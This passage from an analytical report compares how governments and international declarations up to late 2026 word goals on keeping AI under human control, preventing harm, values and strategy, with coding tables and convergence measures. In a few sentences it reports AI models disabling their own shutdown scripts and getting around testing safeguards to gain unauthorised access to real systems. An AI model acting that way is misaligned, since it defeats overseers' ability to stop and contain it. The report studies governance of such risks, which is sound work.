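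This concern has grown over three editions. The second edition, in 2025, added the principle about loss of control. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calling the change a "major leap". Wang thought the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, for the sake of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An American or British author would be less likely to list social stability alongside human survival.

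The 2025 edition also introduced a scale of risk from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that a system's grade depends on where it is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is. The intelligence criterion suggests that the drafters had the control goal in mind, because they would have had little reason to rate more intelligent systems as riskier if they cared only about forbidden content.

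Chinese ministries have gone further with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports on a May 2026 policy from the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk, requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and leaves the final decision with the user. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. If they finish it, China's control goal will be binding in at least one field.

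None of this means China wants to slow AI development. The framework makes innovation the first task of AI policy and treats safety as the point where policy starts and to which it returns. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says Chinese policymakers have generally regarded AI as a powerful technology that standards and state oversight can contain. When the heads of American companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper dismissed the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

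On harm prevention, the framework calls for agreed norms on catastrophic AI risks and prompt action against threats to human survival. It discusses cyberattacks in some detail, including those an agent starts on its own while pursuing a legitimate task.

China states its strategic goal mainly in terms of openness. The first edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (v1.0) favoured open platforms and a broad consensus on global governance. The third edition names a particular platform, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and expresses hope for an agreed global framework soon. The non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China addressed to other states in 2025, makes a similar case for cooperation. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) describes a People's Daily commentary that accused some Americans of zero-sum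 thinking and objected to export controls on chips.

Openness would suit a country that has trouble buying advanced chips, so these appeals are compatible with an ambition to lead. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The difference from Washington is partly one of tone, as American officials say they want to dominate and Chinese officials tend to say that nobody should dominate.

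### The European Union

The European Union has put more of its aims into binding law. One purpose of its AI Act is to protect fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, and the Act applies to public bodies and to private companies that sell AI systems in Europe. Protecting these rights is a value-content goal. China's value rules mostly govern what a chatbot tells its users, whereas European rights protect people from what a system may do to them, for example when an employer uses it to sort job applications.

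The Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models because of the systemic risks they pose. A code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes in an online edition, covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. It asks companies to assess systemic risks, including loss of control.

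Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Europe's control goal therefore has a statute behind it, unlike those in China's framework and the American Accord. However, independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the code for nine months, so its wording may reflect debates among researchers more than the wishes of 27 national governments.

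The EU also has a strategic goal, set out in the introductory part of the Act, of being a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. This is a milder ambition than dominance, because a country can lead in trustworthy AI without having the most powerful models.

### Britain, India and some middle powers

Britain has no general law on AI, so its aims appear mostly in the work of its AI Security Institute. The institute's model tests and Alignment Project fit the goals of harm prevention and control, but neither imposes duties on companies.

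India and many countries of the Global South look first at who gets access to frontier models and on what terms, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay that a Geneva security institute republished. This goal is strategic because it concerns who decides how AI is used, but it doesn't require India to be ahead of anyone. It may also fit the American goal better than China's goal does, because the American delegation at the summit in India was offering to export its technology, and a deal on good terms could satisfy both sides.

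South Korea has passed an AI Framework Act that singles out high-performance systems by their capability, their effect on society and the amount of computing used to build them, with about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a reference point. GCSP finds a similar figure in TC260's standards and in an American draft bill. But governments with different goals can use the same threshold, just as they can impose the same duty to test.

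Singapore has acted as host. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risks among the subjects scientists should study. This shows that Singapore's safety institute considers the problem worth studying, but the document sets research priorities and does not commit Singapore to any rule.

The essay from Geneva argues from this collection that the major powers are beginning to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't reliably predict or control. But for testing before release, it relies partly on a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia and another by the Emirati company G42, none of which is a government. Its main American example is the order of June 2026, which measures only the ability to hack.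 The Accord has since added biological and chemical threats, though as a promise by companies. The case for agreement is therefore strongest on cyberattacks and weaker on mass manipulation, which neither American text mentions.

### The stated goals side by side

The table gives each main text its own row because a government may state a goal in one document and omit it from another. "Silent" means that the text doesn't state the goal, not that the government opposes it. "Open" appears in the last three rows because they rely on a summary or a work programme, which can support an entry but can't show that a goal is missing.

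| Government and text | Control | Harm prevention | Value content | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, order of July 2025 (binds agencies) | Silent | Silent | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Silent |
| United States, order of June 2026 (binds agencies, voluntary for developers) | Silent | Cyberattacks | Silent | "Global AI dominance" |
| United States, Accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | Partial: no hacking "in unintended ways" | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Silent | Silent |
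| China, measures of 2023 (bind public services) | Partial: companies must correct faulty models | Partial: bans on content such as terrorist propaganda | Core socialist values | Independent innovation in chips and algorithms |
| China, Framework 3.0 of 2026 (guidance) | AI always under human control | Cyberattacks and catastrophic risks | Training data that doesn't distort a model's values | Innovation first, no export barriers, shared global rules |
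| European Union, AI Act (binding) and code of practice (voluntary) | Loss of control as a systemic risk | Duties for the most capable models | Fundamental rights | Leadership in trustworthy AI |
| Britain, AI Security Institute (no duties for companies) | Research on alignment | Tests for hacking ability | Open | Open |
| India, official guidance | Open | Guidance on extreme risks | Open | Access to frontier models |
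| South Korea, AI Framework Act (binding) | Open | Scrutiny of high-performance systems | Open | Open |

The harm-prevention column has the fewest gaps, and cyberattacks are the danger it lists most often. In the control column, the broadest Chinese wording has little legal force, and the American wording is sparse. The value-content column shows three detailed programmes, each of which a government has put into its laws or contracts.

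Two texts in the American rows don't mention control, but this is little evidence that the US government doesn't care whether people can stop an AI system. One text is about political bias in software that agencies buy, and the other is about hackers. The omission would mean more in a general law on advanced AI.

### Deciding a hard cell

The American Accord's entry for control is the most doubtful in the table. It depends on the promise that models will not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". One coder might put this under harm prevention because hacking does damage, while another might choose control because "unintended" seems to refer to what the people in charge of the model wanted.

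The sentence contains two goals, so the coder should enter the first part, on monitoring models for cyber threats, under harm prevention and the second part under control. Suppose a model breaks into another company's server during a test but changes nothing. Its developer has broken the promise in the second part although nobody suffered any loss, so that part must cover more than preventing damage. Now suppose a criminal asks the model to break into the same server and it obeys. The model has done what its user intended, so it is no longer clear that the second part applies, and the developer's responsibility would come from the first part instead.

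The next decision is how strong the control entry should be. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, divides loss of control into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A model that accesses the wrong server is an example of deviation, the mildest kind. The Accord also promises that companies will promptly find and resolve "any issues", which implies that they can still correct the model. But it doesn't say what to do about a model that resists correction, while the Chinese framework describes models that tampered with their own shutdown. "Partial" is therefore a fair entry for the Accord, and giving both texts the same mark would make the two governments seem to agree more than their texts show.

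European fundamental rights are hard to classify for a different reason. They fit better under value content, but they could also go under harm prevention, because a violation of rights is a harm and the Act includes serious damage to fundamental rights among the systemic risks of the largest models. A useful test is whether a government with opposite politics could want the same thing. Almost any government wants to prevent an attack on its power grid, but many would reject the European list of rights, or accept it and interpret free expression in their own way. A coder should still note that European officials may not distinguish between the two categories.

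For China, a document's headings can be misleading. Framework 3.0 lists among its AI safety risks the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This entry belongs in the strategic column, although its heading suggests harm prevention, because lifting the controls would help Chinese industry whether or not any model behaved better.

Readers may dispute these decisions, so a coder should keep the operative words and the reason for each entry. A reader who disagrees about the Accord can then change one cell and see whether the overall judgement changes.

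### One word, different aims

Of the terms both governments use, "security" hides the most disagreement. The American and Chinese governments can both sincerely say they want AI security, but part of what each means is security from the other. The American order of June 2026 aims to protect American technology from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", while the Chinese framework calls for protection from countries that withhold technology. Outlook India reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also warned in September 2026 that two American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Free trade in advanced chips would remove one of the risks China lists, but many American officials think it would create a risk for the United States.

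In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of expert views by aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against letting "AI security" become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. She doesn't speak for her government, but her remark shows that a Chinese scholar can hear the English phrase as a pretext for restrictions.

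The word "alignment" has a similar problem. The Accord lists it with "capabilities" as something that companies monitor in connection with cyber, biological and chemical threats. Framework 3.0 uses the Chinese equivalent when it describes models that fail to absorb safety rules during training, which is close to the American sense. It also uses the term for a model's values, and warns that false or biased training data can distort them and lead to illegal output. A model that never carried out a cyberattack but freely criticised the Communist Party could be well aligned by the Accord's standard and badly aligned in Framework 3.0's second sense.

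Both governments also object to "bias". The Chinese framework warns that designers may build their preferences into an algorithm, knowingly or not, and that this can lead to unfair results. The American order of July 2025 also condemns discrimination by race or sex, but it lists "unconscious bias" among the ideological concepts that it says distort a model's answers. A developer who retrained a chatbot to correct for its designers' unconscious bias would be following the Chinese advice, but might have to explain the change when selling the chatbot to the American government.

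Researchers and people who call for a halt to superintelligence use the word for systems that would far surpass humans. But since Trump's order of 29 September 2026, American agencies have had to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. An American promise to keep super intelligence safe could therefore cover software as ordinary as a spam filter. The President's science adviser has until late November to propose a legal definition, which only Congress can write into statute.

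## What joint declarations and summit statements show

Unlike a national strategy, a joint declaration has to be negotiated between governments, so the finished text contains only what all of them would accept. That makes it direct evidence of agreement, but it also often makes the text vague, since negotiators can get past a dispute by choosing a word that each side reads in its own way. Very few of these declarations are binding, so a government can usually sign one without giving up much.

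### How to read a joint text

It helps to start with the list of signatories, preferably from an official copy. After the Paris summit of February 2025, the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) listed 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories of the closing statement. Another online copy of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* omits Cambodia and lists Estonia twice. This omission changes little, but an analyst could reach a different conclusion if France or China were missing.

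A government that did not sign a statement may have objected to the text, but it may also have received no invitation or run out of time to consult its ministries. A missing signature is most informative when the government took part in the talks, declined to sign and explained why. Britain and the United States both attended the 2025 summit but did not sign its statement. According to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, a British spokesperson complained that the text did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Britain apparently wanted the statement to go further on at least one subject, so its refusal to sign is not evidence that it cared less about safety than the states that signed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, raised a quite different objection in his summit speech, where he warned against excessive regulation.

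The next step is to sort the text's sentences by goal, as with a national law, and then look at the verbs. Governments that "recognise" a danger have accepted that it exists, and those that "call for" testing want somebody else to do it. Nobody could prove that a government had failed to "explore" something or "aim to" do it, but a promise that it "will publish" results by a given date can be checked. The grammatical subject matters too. "AI must remain under human control" has a forceful verb, but its subject is AI, so the sentence doesn't commit any person or office to act.

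Undefined terms weaken a promise further. Signatories who promise human control could mean that a person approves each action the system takes, or only that a person can interrupt it, and a system could meet one standard and fail the other. Even a well-defined promise is weak evidence if outsiders can't check whether signatories kept it. A promise to put test results in a public database is easy to check, because anyone can look for the database a year later.

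Three grades are enough to compare how these texts word the control goal. A text gets the grade "risk" if its signatories acknowledge that people could lose control of AI, "aim" if they state that AI should stay under human control, and "undertaking" if at least one of them promises a particular act that would help keep AI under human control. "Silent" and "open" mean the same as they did for national texts. The grade describes only the wording, so a strongly worded text that neither the United States nor China has signed is no evidence of whether those two agree.

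### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed its declaration. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that the signatories agreed that people should make and use AI "in a manner that is safe", and promised policies on transparency and testing as well as a new scientific network. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of substantial risk.

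That phrase gets the grade "risk" because the signatories accepted that a system might not do what people intend, but didn't agree that every system must remain correctable or decide who should ensure this. The phrase is still valuable because the United States and China both signed that description of the problem. The scientific promise was easier to check, and the governments kept it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, credits the Bletchley process with setting up the panel that writes the International AI Safety Report, and notes that an interim edition was ready for the next summit.

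The governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, where ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a more specific statement. They recognised that a model able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and they planned to work on thresholds for deciding when a risk is severe. China, one of the two leading AI powers, had signed the Bletchley declaration and took part in the ministers' session in Seoul, but did not sign the new statement. Comparing the two texts therefore shows movement among the governments that signed both, but it can't show that China and the United States were converging.

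China signed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The host had chosen a wide agenda, and the statement is mostly about access, sustainability and work. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They didn't mention keeping AI under human control.

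China signed a declaration in 2023 that covered loss of control, and a statement in Paris in 2025 that did not. Later in 2025, the Chinese standards committee TC260 added a principle on loss of control to its safety framework, so the omission in Paris probably reflects the summit's agenda more than any change in China's aims.

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration that followed the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary initiatives to achieve it. Trump's science adviser had rejected global governance of AI at the summit, but his government could still endorse the declaration because it required none. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of a common goal. "Secure and trustworthy" could include human control, but a government could also use the phrase to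 mean protection against hackers, so the entry for control is open.

The four summits are a poor way to measure convergence because each host picked a different theme and gathered a different group of signatories. An analyst would need the same governments to answer roughly the same question more than once.

### The Call for Control of September 2026

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It states plainly that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They also wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which is closer to a strategic goal.

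The sentence on control states an aim, but the demands that follow require less of the governments that signed. Under them, companies should develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It isn't clear who would make the testing mandatory. The demand could mean that the signatories should pass a law requiring it, or that each company should require it in its own protocols. Governments should "further develop and coordinate" standards and share reports of serious incidents.

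The signatories used their most cautious wording for their most ambitious proposal, asking members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. A government could meet that request just by discussing the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement neither sets up such a body nor specifies the thresholds.

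Reported totals differ because some count signatories and others count countries. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names, the figure Hindustan Times uses, while *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) counts 20 countries. The list has two more names than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so the group extends beyond the West.

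Reports also differ on whether France signed. The Finnish list doesn't include France, Britain, the United States or China. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission and not for the member states, so anyone who counts her signature for every member of the European Union would include France by mistake. The call remains open to other leaders, so a report that includes France may also be describing a later list. An analyst should record France as absent at launch, give the date of the list, and check it again before using the entry.

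The absence of the United States is easier to interpret, because Trump spoke at the UN General Assembly the next day. Karadeglija quotes him as rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He was objecting to the proposed institution, and perhaps to any international oversight, but this doesn't show that he would object to people being able to stop an AI system. The call combines an aim with a proposal for an institution, so a government that supported only the aim would have had good reason not to sign.

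China's absence is harder to explain, since it has long called for global AI governance and is promoting its own AI organisation. It may have disliked a rival proposal or preferred to deal directly with the United States, or the organisers may not have asked it in time. Two months later, Xi Jinping used almost the same words about human control in a meeting with Trump, so classifying China as opposed to the aim would be a mistake.

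The signatories don't all give the call the same weight either. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading the international effort, he said it was working alongside its partners and pointed to domestic legislation on chatbots. Karadeglija also reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Canada therefore seems to want some kind of institution, though its ministers had not committed to the one in the call.

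### What governments agreed in Paris in November 2026

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies for a meeting that some joined by video. It produced one text, which governments have published under different titles, so the Paris "declaration" and the Paris "call" are the same agreement. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the same sentence as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) uses both words in its title.

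The signatories open by reaffirming a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available, and they agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Nearly every government could accept these statements, so the commitments that follow are better evidence of convergence.

*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, describes the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers will work on a common framework for testing advanced models, building on an existing international network of measurement bodies. Evaluators will look especially at malicious use for hacking and for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and at scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive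 results in a standard format in a public repository.

They also promised to improve early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and will consider setting up a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to create secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, and policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to create ways to interrupt them.

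The promise to build a shutdown mechanism, together with the tests for loss of control, makes the Paris text the strongest of the joint texts on control. Its grade is "undertaking" because a developer that can't interrupt its model has broken a promise. But that promise comes from companies. The governments that signed have endorsed it and taken on related work, but they haven't promised to require a shutdown mechanism by law. A shutdown mechanism is also not enough if a model can disable it, and TC260's framework cites cases in which models disabled a shutdown script.

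Outsiders will be able to check whether the public repository exists and whether the developers have published what they know about their models' risks. They will find it harder to check a shutdown mechanism inside a company's data centre unless the independent experts get in. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gives neither a timetable nor penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's content but thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

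BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the six government signatories. All except France had also signed the Call for Control. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) names all ten companies that signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Google and Meta did not sign.

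More governments attended than signed. ABC Color's list of participants includes the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, and the office of the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. None of these four countries is among the six signatories, although Global News names Japan as an early supporter. Global News may have confused attending with signing, or Japan may have endorsed the text later, since this text is also open to new signatories. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A government with that view might well support the meeting but hesitate over a common framework.

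The missing signatures of countries that took part in Paris deserve more weight than those of Germany or Singapore, which signed the Call for Control but don't appear among the Paris participants. But without a public explanation from the United Kingdom or the United States, an analyst can record only that they were present and did not sign. The commitments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft should not be credited to the United States either, because the companies signed only for themselves and their government chose not to sign.

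### The United States and China

Washington and Beijing mostly discuss AI in private, so the public evidence consists largely of readouts, each government's own account of a meeting. If a point appears in both readouts, the two sides very probably agreed on it. If it appears in only one, the other government may dispute it, consider it unimportant, or prefer not to commit itself in public.

The clearest agreement between the United States and China predates the current American administration. When President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is fairly precise because it covers a single decision, and officials on both sides can tell when someone is making it. But neither government can inspect the other's command system, and software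 might shape the decision long before a person takes it, for example by misidentifying a flock of birds as a missile. Trump also took office two months later, so the agreement is evidence of the American position in 2024, not necessarily the current one.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, that the Beijing and Washington meetings had produced consensus on a range of issues, which officials now had to put into practice. He was speaking of US-China relations as a whole, so his remark doesn't show what, if anything, the two governments agreed on AI.

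The Washington meeting produced the more concrete result on AI. Axios reported that the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Despite the different names, the governments may have the same talks in mind, since "super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's term for AI in general. According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

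Even rivals with very different aims could want the incident channel. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese bank from an American server, both governments would benefit from learning quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. Setting up the channel is therefore only modest evidence that they share the goal of preventing harm. Its first serious use would be better evidence, especially if a government used it to report an embarrassing failure by one of its own developers.

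The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ in substance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the American account, which Bessent gave in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said the agreement meant that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

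These versions set different requirements. Suppose a commander orders an attack, and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets for six hours. The attack meets Bessent's last version because a person was involved in launching it, but it fails his opening version because the drones made many military decisions without human involvement. Military planners would need to know which version the presidents had accepted, which can't be established from an interview.

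"Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision but adds very little to it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

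In the Chinese account, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His words cover civilian systems as well as weapons, so they are broader than anything Bessent described. They also match TC260's framework, which suggests that this has become Beijing's standard wording. But Global Times presents the sentence as Xi's own appeal and doesn't report that Trump agreed. It also doesn't mention the agreement on military decisions that Bessent considered one of the trip's major achievements.

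Both accounts can be accurate. Xi may have made a general appeal, and the presidents may then have agreed on its military part. Neither government has claimed that the two countries agreed to keep AI in general under human control. An analyst who made that claim would be combining the broad scope of the Chinese account with the agreement reported in the American one.

Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in an interview, but VOA reported in the last week of November that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The evidence for it is therefore weaker than for the 2024 nuclear understanding, which covers much less but appeared in both governments' accounts. Bessent is also the Treasury secretary and has no authority over how the American armed forces use AI. A Pentagon order, or a Chinese statement with the same content, would be considerably stronger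 evidence than his interview.

In his Shenzhen remarks, as quoted by VOA, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and also said that "we have to watch it". He was objecting to governments controlling an industry, whereas Xi was speaking of people controlling machines. Searching the two leaders' statements for the word "control" would therefore suggest a direct contradiction where there may not be one.

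Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he defended limits on the chips China can buy. So the two governments could agree that a person must authorise an attack while each tries to have better weapons than the other.

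### The G20 and the question of new institutions

The G20 is one of the few bodies in which the American and Chinese governments regularly approve the same text. The United States chairs it in 2026. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported on 1 September that the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. G20 ministers, then meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, approved a set of principles and a longer statement on 2 September.

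The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contain no clause calling on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, describes them as doing so. The ministers say that they aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", to limit new regulation to gaps in those rules, and to consider what would be lost by delaying the adoption of a technology. A government could set up a new agency to fill a gap without departing from these aims.

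Eastland's description fits the American request better than the text the ministers adopted. Other members may have resisted an explicit ban on new institutions, or the American drafters may have decided they could get unanimity only without one. Either way, the principles are good evidence of what the United States wanted the others to accept, but they don't show that the others accepted such a ban.

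The G20 ministers agreed to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while allowing for international discussions. Less than three weeks later, four G20 members (Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye) signed the Call for Control. The two positions are compatible, since a government can develop its own policies and also explore a new institution, but the four signatures suggest that the G20 text rules out little.

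Eastland reports that every member endorsed the principles, including China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The agreement covered innovation, investment, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. In the accompanying statement (G20, 2026), ministers affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through free competition. China endorsed this although its rules let the authorities block foreign AI services. It almost certainly did not mean that its citizens should be free to choose any American chatbot, so its signature is poor evidence of what it wants.

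Neither G20 text states that AI should remain under human control, though the ministers refer repeatedly to secure and trustworthy AI and to protecting people from risks. They had met to discuss innovation, so their silence on control doesn't mean they rejected it.

As of late November 2026, the G20's leaders are due to consider the principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but they may not agree on a joint text. According to The Rio Times' *G20 Talks Done, Miami Summit Is Next Test* (2026), the foreign ministers ended their October meeting in Atlanta without a communiqué, largely because of disagreements over Russia's war in Ukraine. The American chair instead issued his own statement, which recorded no agreements. If Miami also ends with only a chair's statement, it should count as an American text, whatever it contains about AI. If the leaders adopt the Carolina Principles unchanged,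 they will endorse the ministers' agreement at a higher level but add no new content. An explicit clause against new AI bodies would be more informative, because the leaders who signed the Call for Control would have to accept it, refuse it or explain how it fits with the Call.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to make AI a priority for the group and make progress on international standards, with help from Britain's AI Security Institute. So far this shows only what Britain wants, but the presidency would be a chance to get the American and Chinese governments to sign the same sentence about control. Because the G20 works by consensus, either government could insist on weaker wording, and a member that disliked a common standard could quote the Carolina text on national sovereignty.

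### The texts coded for control

The table covers only the control goal, which a text may omit even if it contains detailed commitments on other subjects. The two Shenzhen accounts have separate rows because the governments published no common text.

The Paris text of November 2026 is the most debatable entry. A stricter coder could give the governments an "aim" and only the companies an "undertaking", since only developers promised to make their models interruptible. "Undertaking" seems right for the document as a whole because the governments also agreed to work towards common tests that cover loss of control. In a comparison of governments, however, the text should count for less than a promise to require shutdown mechanisms by law.

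Since the Bletchley summit, most of the stronger commitments on human control of AI have come from texts that the United States and China did not both sign. The exception is their understanding on nuclear weapons, which covers only the decision to use them. Both governments have signed several broad texts, but these either leave out human control or use words too general to show whether the governments meant to include it.

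| Text or account | United States | China | What it contains on control | Grade | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | "Issues of control" as a source of risk | Risk | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Models that could evade human oversight | Risk | No |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Aim, for one decision | No |
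| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Nothing | Silent | Not applicable |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Only general words about secure and trustworthy AI | Open | No |
| G20 principles and statement, September 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing | Silent | Not applicable |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Absent at launch | Absent at launch | AI "must remain" under human control | Aim | No, but it proposes an institution that could |
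| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | Announced a dialogue and an incident channel | Announced a dialogue | No agreed wording on control | Open | Only if the governments disclose how they use the channel |
| Paris text, November 2026 | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign | Mechanisms to interrupt models, tests for loss of control | Undertaking, mainly by companies | Partly |
| Shenzhen, Bessent's account, November 2026 | Reported an agreement | Not in the Chinese account | Humans involved in military decisions | Aim, for military use | No |
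| Shenzhen, Chinese account, November 2026 | No reply reported | Xi's appeal | AI always under human control | Aim | No |

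## Comparing national strategies and laws by numbers

An analyst can classify a dozen official texts by hand and remember the reason for each choice, but this is impractical for the whole world's texts. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 95 countries had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025, and most major economies had revised theirs or were revising them. To follow so many governments over several years, an analyst has to turn their texts into numbers and define exactly what counts as convergence.

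### Spread, catching up and distance from a model

Political scientists developed the usual measures of convergence by studying older subjects such as environmental standards. Holzinger and Knill, in *Theoretical framework*, start from sigma-convergence, which is a fall in the standard deviation over time. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical member of a group lies from the group's average.

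Suppose coders score the official texts of four invented governments on the control goal. A score of 0 means the texts contain no requirements about human direction of AI, and 10 means they impose a detailed and binding duty. The governments score 8, 3, 5 and 6, so the average is 5.5 and the scores differ from it by 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The squares of these differences average 3.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.8. Three years later the coders score the newest texts at 8, 6, 6 and 7. The standard deviation is now about 0.8, less than half what it was, so the four have converged.

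Beta-convergence means that laggards move faster than leaders. The government that started at 8 gained nothing, those at 5 and 6 gained one point each, and the one at 3 gained three. In a straight-line fit to these figures, each extra point at the start is associated with a gain about 0.6 points smaller. Laggards can move faster without the spread shrinking. If one government jumps from 4 to 9 while another stays at 6, the gap between them grows from 2 to 3.

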